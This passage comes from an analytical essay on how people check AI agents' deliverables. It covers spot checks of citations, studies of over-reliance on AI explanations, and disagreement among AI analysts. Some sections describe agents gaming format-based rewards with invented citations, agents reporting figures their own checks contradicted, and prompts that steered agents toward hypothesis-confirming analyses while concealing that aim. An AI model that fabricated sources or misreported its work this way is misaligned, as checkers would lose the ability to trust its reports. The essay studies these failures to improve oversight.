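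In 30 failed replies, the agent ran a check of this kind that pointed to the right answer, but still reported the printed figure. A note that the agent checked a figure is therefore of little use unless it includes the check's result.

Agreement between agents can mislead in the same way. For 62% of the wrong numbers, another agent had given the same number. A majority vote would have been right on at most 50 of the 70 questions, although at least one attempt was right on 68.

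### Would rewarding the format make this worse?

A company that wants checkable work may score agents on whether their deliverables contain sources, formulas and tests, and developers may do the same in training. Agents can then score just as well with sources, formulas and tests that are useless for checking, which take less work to produce. For example, an agent can make up a citation with a plausible title instead of finding a real source that supports the claim.

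The scoring in TreasuryQA Bench has a similar weakness. A reply that admits failure gets the same score as a wrong number, so an agent loses nothing by guessing, and one trained on this score would have no reason to learn to admit failure. One of Grok's answers was 1234.56. But neither Tambi and colleagues nor Sánchez tested how agents respond to such rewards, so this is an inference from the incentives.

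The usual reply is that spot checks remove the advantage of faking, provided the checker fully verifies each item sampled. Suppose a report needs 40 citations and finding a real source takes five minutes. Inventing half of them saves 100 minutes, and a checker who only counts citations won't notice. Now suppose the checker looks up three at random, recognises an invented one 90% of the time, and sends the whole report back if any fails, which adds 200 minutes of work. The chance of rejection is about 83%, so inventing half the citations saves 100 minutes but adds an expected 167. Inventing only two saves 10 minutes but adds an expected 26 or so.

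The result depends on the penalty. If the agent only had to replace each citation that failed, at five minutes each, inventing half the citations would save 100 minutes and add an expected seven minutes of replacement work.

The public cases show how many citations a checker would have to follow. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one bad citation.

| Document | Bad citations | 5 followed | 10 followed | 20 followed |
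|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG's report on AI agents | 40 of 45 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 100% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | 38% | 64% | 89% |
| ENISA's threat report | 26 of 492 | 24% | 42% | 67% |

A few minutes of checking would have been enough to find invented sources in KPMG's report. In ENISA's report they were rarer, and a careful checker who followed ten footnotes would more likely than not have found nothing wrong. A program that searches for every cited title is better suited to finding such rare cases.

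The checker also has to confirm that the source supports the claim, not just that it exists. Otherwise the agent is rewarded for citing real sources that don't support its claims, which take longer to expose than invented ones. If the agent misreads the task and writes a test based on that misreading, the test will pass, so the checker needs to try a small case of their own.

Training involves far more outputs than people can spot-check, so developers would want an AI model to do much of the checking. Tambi and colleagues gave an AI judge the correct answers and had it check their agents' replies. It still passed 32 wrong replies, most of them off by a single digit.

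## Whether cheaper checking leads people to catch more errors

A cheap check, such as searching for the titles in Deloitte's footnotes, helps only if someone makes it.

The case for checkable formats rests on three premises:

1. The format makes a check cheaper.
2. When checks are cheaper, people check more often or more carefully.
3. The extra checking catches more errors.

There is good evidence that deliverables can be designed to be faster to check. Guan's readers, for example, needed 9 seconds per claim instead of 31. Whether people also catch more errors depends on how they respond to the new format. They may just finish sooner, like the readers of basketball summaries who worked faster with linked numbers but found no more errors. The format may also make a wrong answer look so well supported that people check it less carefully than before.

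### Checking as a choice

Experiments measure over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Many studies found that explanations from the AI don't reduce it, and some researchers blamed human bias. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In the earlier studies, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

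One experiment tested whether people catch more errors when checking is easier. It used mazes, which Fok and Weld also use as an illustration. Online participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

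In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). On the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no effect, the estimated reduction was 0.16 in small mazes, 0.92 in medium ones and 1.74 in large ones, and only the last is clearly above zero. In a small maze, the route saves hardly any effort because the maze is so easy to solve without it.

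Another 170 participants received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the same route drawn, and about as many as people who saw no route. This is good evidence for the second and third premises, because the written and drawn routes contained the same information and differed only in the effort needed to use them.

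In an extreme version, the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program can colour an error only if it can locate it, and in that case it could simply reject the answer. The business equivalent is showing a failed control total in red, which also works only for errors that a program can find.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to checkers. Every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw, and recognising a wall takes no expertise, whereas a query that fails to subtract returns has no flaw so obvious. The participants had also practised with the AI beforehand and seen it make mistakes.

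### When highlights make wrong answers more convincing

A format can save time and still lead people to miss more errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and then highlight where the answer used each one. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to maths problems and questions about a text, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either highlighted answers or the same kind of answers without highlights.

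| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62 s | 47 s |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With the highlights, the students took about a quarter less time, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. The students' accuracy on correct answers improved slightly, but results varied widely between students, so this improvement may be due to chance. The drop in accuracy on wrong answers was three times as large.

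Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still increase the share of correct verdicts in practice, because models are usually right. On their figures, the share increases when more than about 75% of the answers are correct. But this measure gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

In the earlier example, where a missed error wastes 600 minutes, catching 55% of errors instead of 72% would waste about ten more minutes per deliverable. Fewer false alarms would save about one minute, assuming each false alarm wastes 20 minutes, and the quicker check would save 15 seconds.

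One possible remedy is to show the model's confidence in each highlight. Nguyen and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Confidence scores would help only if they were lower for wrong answers, but stated confidence was a weak guide to errors in Ahuja's tests.

### Evidence from the source and argument from the model

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar problem with explanations. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict and reasons, both, or two ChatGPT texts that argued opposite sides.

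ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly, separately for claims where ChatGPT's explanation was right and claims where it was wrong. The claims are split the same way for the groups that never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
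| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages.

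The readers would have scored slightly higher by accepting every explanation. For every 100 claims, they overruled about eight of the 22 wrong explanations but also about ten of the 78 right ones.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and current models make fewer mistakes. But readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, so their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

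These results suggest a distinction between evidence from the source and argument from the model. A Wikipedia passage is the same whether the model is right or wrong, but an explanation changes with the model's answer, so a wrong answer comes with an argument for it. The study doesn't fully separate the effects of the two, because the people who saw only passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict. The verdict alone may have misled some of the others.

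Some formats depend only partly on the model. The model supplies the route through a maze, but anyone can compare it with the walls. Highlights mark real facts in the question, but the model chooses which ones, so any it misses stay unmarked. Quotations have the same weakness, and some of the workers found ChatGPT's explanations convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

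The agent doesn't control the official definition or finance's published total, so it should present this evidence for the $4.21M revenue figure before any argument of its own.

### The errors people overlook

People find it harder to notice something missing than something wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers an image, a short scenario and an AI's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning, and they asked the workers directly whether there was one.

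| Planted error | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| None | 15.5% |

Some workers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But they were told to think about errors, and people who are just reading a report probably notice fewer. Missing steps also seem to be the most common fault in practice. When the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six models, 56% to 68% of it was missing something important, depending on the model.

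Workers who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as those who had read flawless reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who noticed the error gave an average rating of 1.99. Overlooking a mistake therefore leaves a checker with little extra doubt that might prompt a second look.

Readers can miss omissions in deliverables that show their support well, because links and highlights draw attention to what is there. A fixed layout may help with some omissions. If every revenue report has a line for returns, a reader can see when that line is blank.

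### How often people check

In the experiments so far, participants were asked to check. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed people who had a different task. Twenty people with no training in data analysis used ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars and wrote down what they learned from the charts, with no time limit.

Of the 60 sessions, 26 produced a poor or unusable chart, a false conclusion in the participant's notes, or both. The researchers recorded only three attempts to verify ChatGPT's data or methods, such as asking for the formula. One participant said ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong" but made none of these attempts.

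Two other participants received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and revenues, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Either participant could have asked which measure their chart showed, but neither was among the three.

The second premise looks weak here if only time counts, since asking takes a few seconds. But these beginners also needed enough skill to know that the choice between an average and a total matters before they could think of asking. Lee and colleagues note that remedies such as showing sources or confidence generally assume that users can judge the evidence. The count may also miss people who silently compared a chart with the data.

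People describe their own habits more favourably. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 187 users of language models, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of these, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of those who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries without checking them.

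The 38% and the three attempts aren't directly comparable because they come from different people doing different work. A fairer comparison is within the chart study, where participants rated their intention to verify at 2.93 out of 5 on average, near the middle of the scale, but tried to verify something only three times in 60 sessions.

A quarter of the users in the survey said that whether they check depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is sensible. Others said they check when an answer seems strange, but a revenue figure from the wrong table can look normal, especially when it is neatly formatted.

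### Remedies with test results

Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people a bonus for each large maze they got right, one cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. An employer could try something similar by holding checkers accountable for the errors they miss, though a small bonus in an online experiment is weak evidence about office work.

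Making people think before they see the AI's reasoning has also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that did this, for example by making people wait for the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. They did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which may make such a design hard to keep in a commercial product.

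Showing people arguments for both sides involves a similar trade-off. Compared with a single explanation, in the study by Si and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people would catch about five more errors per 100 claims but reject about 11 more correct answers. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could for a figure in a board paper.

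When people saw the source passages as well as the explanation, their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, compared with 35% with the explanation alone. That difference could be due to chance, and each claim took 2.7 minutes to check. An agent that attaches its sources to a persuasive paragraph may therefore give checkers more to read without helping them catch many more errors.

Tone also affects how often people report errors. Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "clearly" or "perhaps". Workers reported an error 40.5% of the time when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. The effect was strongest for missing steps. Leaving "clearly" and "without doubt" out of a deliverable takes no extra work.

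Telling the checker what kind of error to look for may also help, although Park and colleagues tested this only on AI checkers. When asked to find errors in general, the AI detected 31% of the missing steps. When given a list of error types that included missing steps, it detected 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When asked specifically about missing steps, it detected 90% but raised a false alarm on half of the flawless explanations.

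## Work that has no cheap check

Some work takes a lot of effort to check even when the checker has time, wants to find errors and knows what kind to look for. A better format removes only some of that effort.

### What makes a check expensive

Suppose an agent reads a company's 400 supplier contracts and reports that only one lets the supplier raise prices without notice. Anyone can check that clause in seconds. But no quotation can support the claim that the other 399 contracts have no such clause, and a missed one could be on any page.

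Sometimes the only standard for the work is someone's judgement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the example of designing a compelling logo. A program can check a logo's size and colours, but a person has to decide whether it is compelling.

Nobody can check some work when it is delivered, such as a forecast of next year's sales. Even once the sales are known, a single result is only weak evidence about the forecasting method. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance to events that happen 60% of the time. A checker would need about 35 forecasts to have a good chance of noticing the error, which would take nearly three years at one forecast a month.

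Other results depend on choices that reasonable people make differently. To find out whether a new warehouse has shortened delivery times, an analyst must decide which months to compare, which orders to leave out, how to treat orders that never arrived and how to average the rest. Four choices with three reasonable options each give 81 possible analyses, which may give different answers.

Finally, a piece of work can fail even though every part is right. A plan for moving an office may give the correct time for each step and still fail because two steps need the only lift on the same morning. A plan with 30 steps has 435 pairs of steps that might conflict.

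### Valid analyses with opposite conclusions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They gave AI agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more TV news choose political labels that match their policy views more closely. Each agent cleaned the data, chose a method, wrote the code and decided whether the data supported the hypothesis.

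The researchers used four models and five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. In the last two, the researchers told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, using much stronger terms in the final version. An AI auditor then read the full log of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsuitable methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

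The runs that passed still produced conflicting results. On the TV news question, some showed a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many other factors to control for and how to combine survey years.

The attitude that the prompt assigned to the agent also shifted its conclusions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and most determined prompts for TV news, and by 66 for programming. Telling the agent to look for support made a large difference, while describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs told to look for support and under a quarter of the others, which narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it.

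Reproducing the results exactly would not reveal any of this. Every prompt required code that another expert could use to reproduce the results, including the most extreme prompt, which also told the agent not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report. A checker who runs the script gets the same number but doesn't see the analyses that the agent tried and dropped, or those that another agent would have chosen. If 20% of the valid analyses support a hypothesis, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one that does, and someone can deliver that one and leave out the rest.

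People disagree like this too. In an earlier study of the same football data, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole spread of results and the exact prompts. Specifying the choices in advance also helps. When they gave agents one human team's documented method, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

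The models date from 2025. Which analyses count as valid depends on the auditor, which was also one of the four models tested. It rejected 18% of its own model's runs and 26% to 48% of the other models' runs. Its own model may have done better work, or the auditor may be biased toward its own style.

### Research that ran but did not answer the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was whether people can break a language model's personality down into traits and adjust them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 for its own model use, plus computing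 for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and supplying a script to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

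The detector paper's results did not support its conclusion. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Like the claim about the contracts, this is a claim that something doesn't exist, but here nobody can list all the signals that might work.

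To reach these verdicts, the authors had to read the papers closely, including the appendices, and know a good deal that wasn't in them. Viet Nguyen noticed that the main text and an appendix of the detector paper described different alarm methods, and recognised both from earlier publications. The agent had also written its own version of a competing method although the original code was public, so the comparison may have been unfair. Its proposed alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data; guessing would score 0.5.

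David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make its control over the model look better than it was.

Kirgis and colleagues write that such grading takes experts days, and these experts had already spent months on the same questions. The format added to the work, since Africa found the prose so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

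AI reviewers may offer a first check that takes less effort. The reviewer built into the agents' set-up raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones, and a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, we can't tell from the study whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

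Two papers are a small sample. The graders had also answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, they gave specific reasons, many of which also appeared in the agents' own AI reviews.

### Changing what the agent delivers

Husain describes two products he advised on where a different deliverable made this kind of work easier to check. He illustrates them with sketches but gives no measurements.

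The first product read an injured worker's medical records and wrote an expert report, often fifty pages or longer. The doctor is accountable for the report, and checking it against the records can take as long as writing it. Husain advised the founder to have the tool deliver its findings first. In his sketch, the tool goes through 18 records and lists 24 findings, each with a link to the relevant page. The doctor includes or dismisses each finding, and the tool builds the report from those included.

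In the sketch of the original report, the tool attributes the patient's back injury to an accident in March 2025 and states that no earlier back treatment was documented. The new findings include a 2019 back strain mentioned on the intake form and opposite results that two doctors recorded for the same test. A doctor reading a fifty-page narrative could easily miss both.

Confirming the 24 findings doesn't show whether the tool missed any, so the doctor still depends on it to find what matters. The doctor also still has to judge whether the accident caused the injury, but can now see the conflicting evidence.

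The second product originally wrote lesson plans for physical education teachers from scratch, and the teacher had to judge the whole plan. In the redesign, it starts from a plan already in use at 14 schools and marks its changes. For a 45-minute class with 12 cones and six balls, its two edits shorten the warm-up from ten minutes to eight and replace four stations that use hoops and eight balls with three that use cones and six balls. The teacher can accept or reject each edit.

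This works well if the unchanged parts suit the new class, but they may not. The adapted plan in the sketch calls for three station markers, which aren't on the teacher's equipment list. Neither edit mentions them, so a teacher who reviewed only the edits would miss the problem. A program could compare the plan's equipment list with the teacher's. A program should also produce the list of edits, because an agent that describes its own changes may leave one out.

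### Delegating only what someone can verify

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if its output can be verified. Under their "contract-first decomposition", if an output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits the task into smaller ones until each can be verified by an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. It assigns people the steps that need human judgement.

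If a manager asks whether to raise the price of Product A by 5%, the agent could split its answer into four parts and label each one.

| Part | How to test it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at past prices | Re-run the query | Matches finance's total |
| Competitors' prices | Open the quoted pages | Quotations found on 6 October |
| Sales the company would lose | Compare several reasonable methods | 2% to 9%, depending on the method |
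| Recommendation to raise the price | No test before the decision | Judgement, for the pricing manager |

The labels show the manager where to spend time. A 5% price increase raises revenue only if the company loses less than about 4.8% of its unit sales, so the answer depends on the third row. Without labels, two well-supported parts could make the whole recommendation look well supported, much as accurate tables lent credibility to invented claims in the paper Sánchez was preparing.

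Splitting work into parts does not make every error easy to find. A script that reproduced every number in the detector paper could not test whether those numbers support its conclusion. A reviewer would have to pick out that conclusion as a separate claim and judge it. Splitting the office move into 30 steps also doesn't show that two of them need the same lift, so someone has to check how the steps fit together.

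Tomašev and colleagues accept that people may disagree about subjective work even with precise grading rules, and that errors may surface long after a task is finished. They suggest that the agent post a deposit, which it can lose if someone successfully challenges the work within a set period, and that errors found later should still damage its reputation. These measures give the agent a reason to be careful and may compensate the customer, but they don't make errors easier to find.

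### Asking several agents

When a result depends on defensible choices, a manager can give the same question to several agents independently and compare their answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents used the same data on a large US stock fund to test six hypotheses about trading quality. Most of the disagreement came from a few choices, and one choice could account for nearly all of it. Agents that made the same choice got similar results, so a checker can concentrate on that choice instead of reading 150 analyses. AI review left the disagreement almost unchanged.

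Agents don't always disagree this much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), their estimates mostly stayed close to the range of human researchers' conclusions, and the disagreements centred on one concept. A checker who sees only one run can't tell whether other runs would disagree widely or only slightly. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) examines how alternative choices affect published results, but it analyses each paper only once and notes that different agents might have produced different lists of choices.

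Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share a misreading. Suppose the wording of 5% of requests leads every agent to the same misreading, and each agent makes its own mistakes on 5% of the rest. A single agent is then wrong about 10% of the time. When two agents agree, they are still wrong about 5.5% of the time, and adding a third doesn't lower that rate.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the detector question a second time with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and the finding was again negative. Both agents had relied on weak experiments, so their agreement doesn't confirm that no good detector exists.

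Tomašev and colleagues mention a scheme that rewards agents whose answer matches the majority. This may discourage careless work, but it would also penalise an agent that noticed something the others had missed, even though a dissenting answer may be the most useful one for a checker to read.

### Making a claim of absence testable

An agent can make a claim of absence easier to test by stating exactly where it looked. In Husain's medical sketch, one finding is that no imaging appears in the file after 18 March 2025. The doctor can check this against 18 records. To check the broader claim that the patient had no later scans, the doctor would have to ask every hospital.

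For the contracts, as for a dataset, the agent should deliver its search terms and the clauses it rejected. It should also list any files it couldn't read. If 12 contracts are illegible scans, the checker can start with those.

The checker can then read a random sample of the rest, but finding no such clause there supports only the claim that few of them have it, not that none do. If exactly one other contract has the clause, a sample of 60 has only a 15% chance of including it. The checker would have to read about 380 for a 95% chance.

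Testing the search itself takes less work. Before the agent starts, the manager can add ten contracts known to contain the clause in different wordings, without telling the agent which ones they are. If the agent finds all ten, the manager can be 95% confident that it finds at least 74% of clauses like these, though it could still miss clauses with unusual wording.

Narrowing a claim can also make it less useful. When AI reviewers criticised the agents' research papers, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. According to Africa, the hypotheses in the personality study became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded one after another. If a manager needs to know before signing a deal that no contract has the clause, a well-documented search of half the contracts isn't enough.

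### Leaving the task with a person

If checking an agent's work takes as long as doing it, a person may as well do the work themselves. Tomašev and colleagues note that for some small tasks, the overhead of arranging, monitoring and verifying delegation exceeds the value of the task.

For larger tasks, a person can keep the parts that need judgement. Both authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and their ability to run real experiments, and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents did badly at deciding which data would be convincing and when to abandon an approach, so a researcher could keep those decisions and delegate the literature reviews, initial hypotheses and experiments.

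Giving a task to a person doesn't make the result easier to verify. A human forecast also takes a year to test, and the 29 human teams disagreed about the referees. But a person who has worked through the data can often explain which choices mattered, and an organisation can hold that person responsible.

There is also a longer-term reason to keep some work with people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing routine work may lose the ability to judge it, and suggest sometimes giving them tasks that an agent could do. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that junior staff become experts partly by doing the routine work that companies are now automating. A company that delegates all its contract reviews may eventually have nobody who can tell when a review is wrong.

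### Whether checkable work crowds out the rest

One objection to favouring checkable work is that the answers to the most important questions are often the hardest to check. A company could end up with flawless monthly revenue reports and no serious attempt to find out why customers are leaving. Catalini and colleagues see the same danger for the whole economy, where they expect agents to produce more and more work that does well on whatever people measure but fails to achieve what they wanted. The research agents came close to this, as they produced reproducible results and thorough lists of limitations but made little progress on the questions.

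The rule limits only what people hand over without expert review, and they can still work on anything else themselves. Delegating important work that nobody can check would be worse than doing it slowly. If agents take over the checkable parts, experts will have more time for the rest.

That holds only if the company gives them the time. If a manager judges staff by how many reports they finish, they will produce more reports, and an expert who spends three days deciding whether one conclusion is sound will look unproductive. In the pricing example, the hours saved on the sales query could go into the third row of the table. The company might try the higher price in one region for a month, which would replace part of the argument about methods with a measurement.
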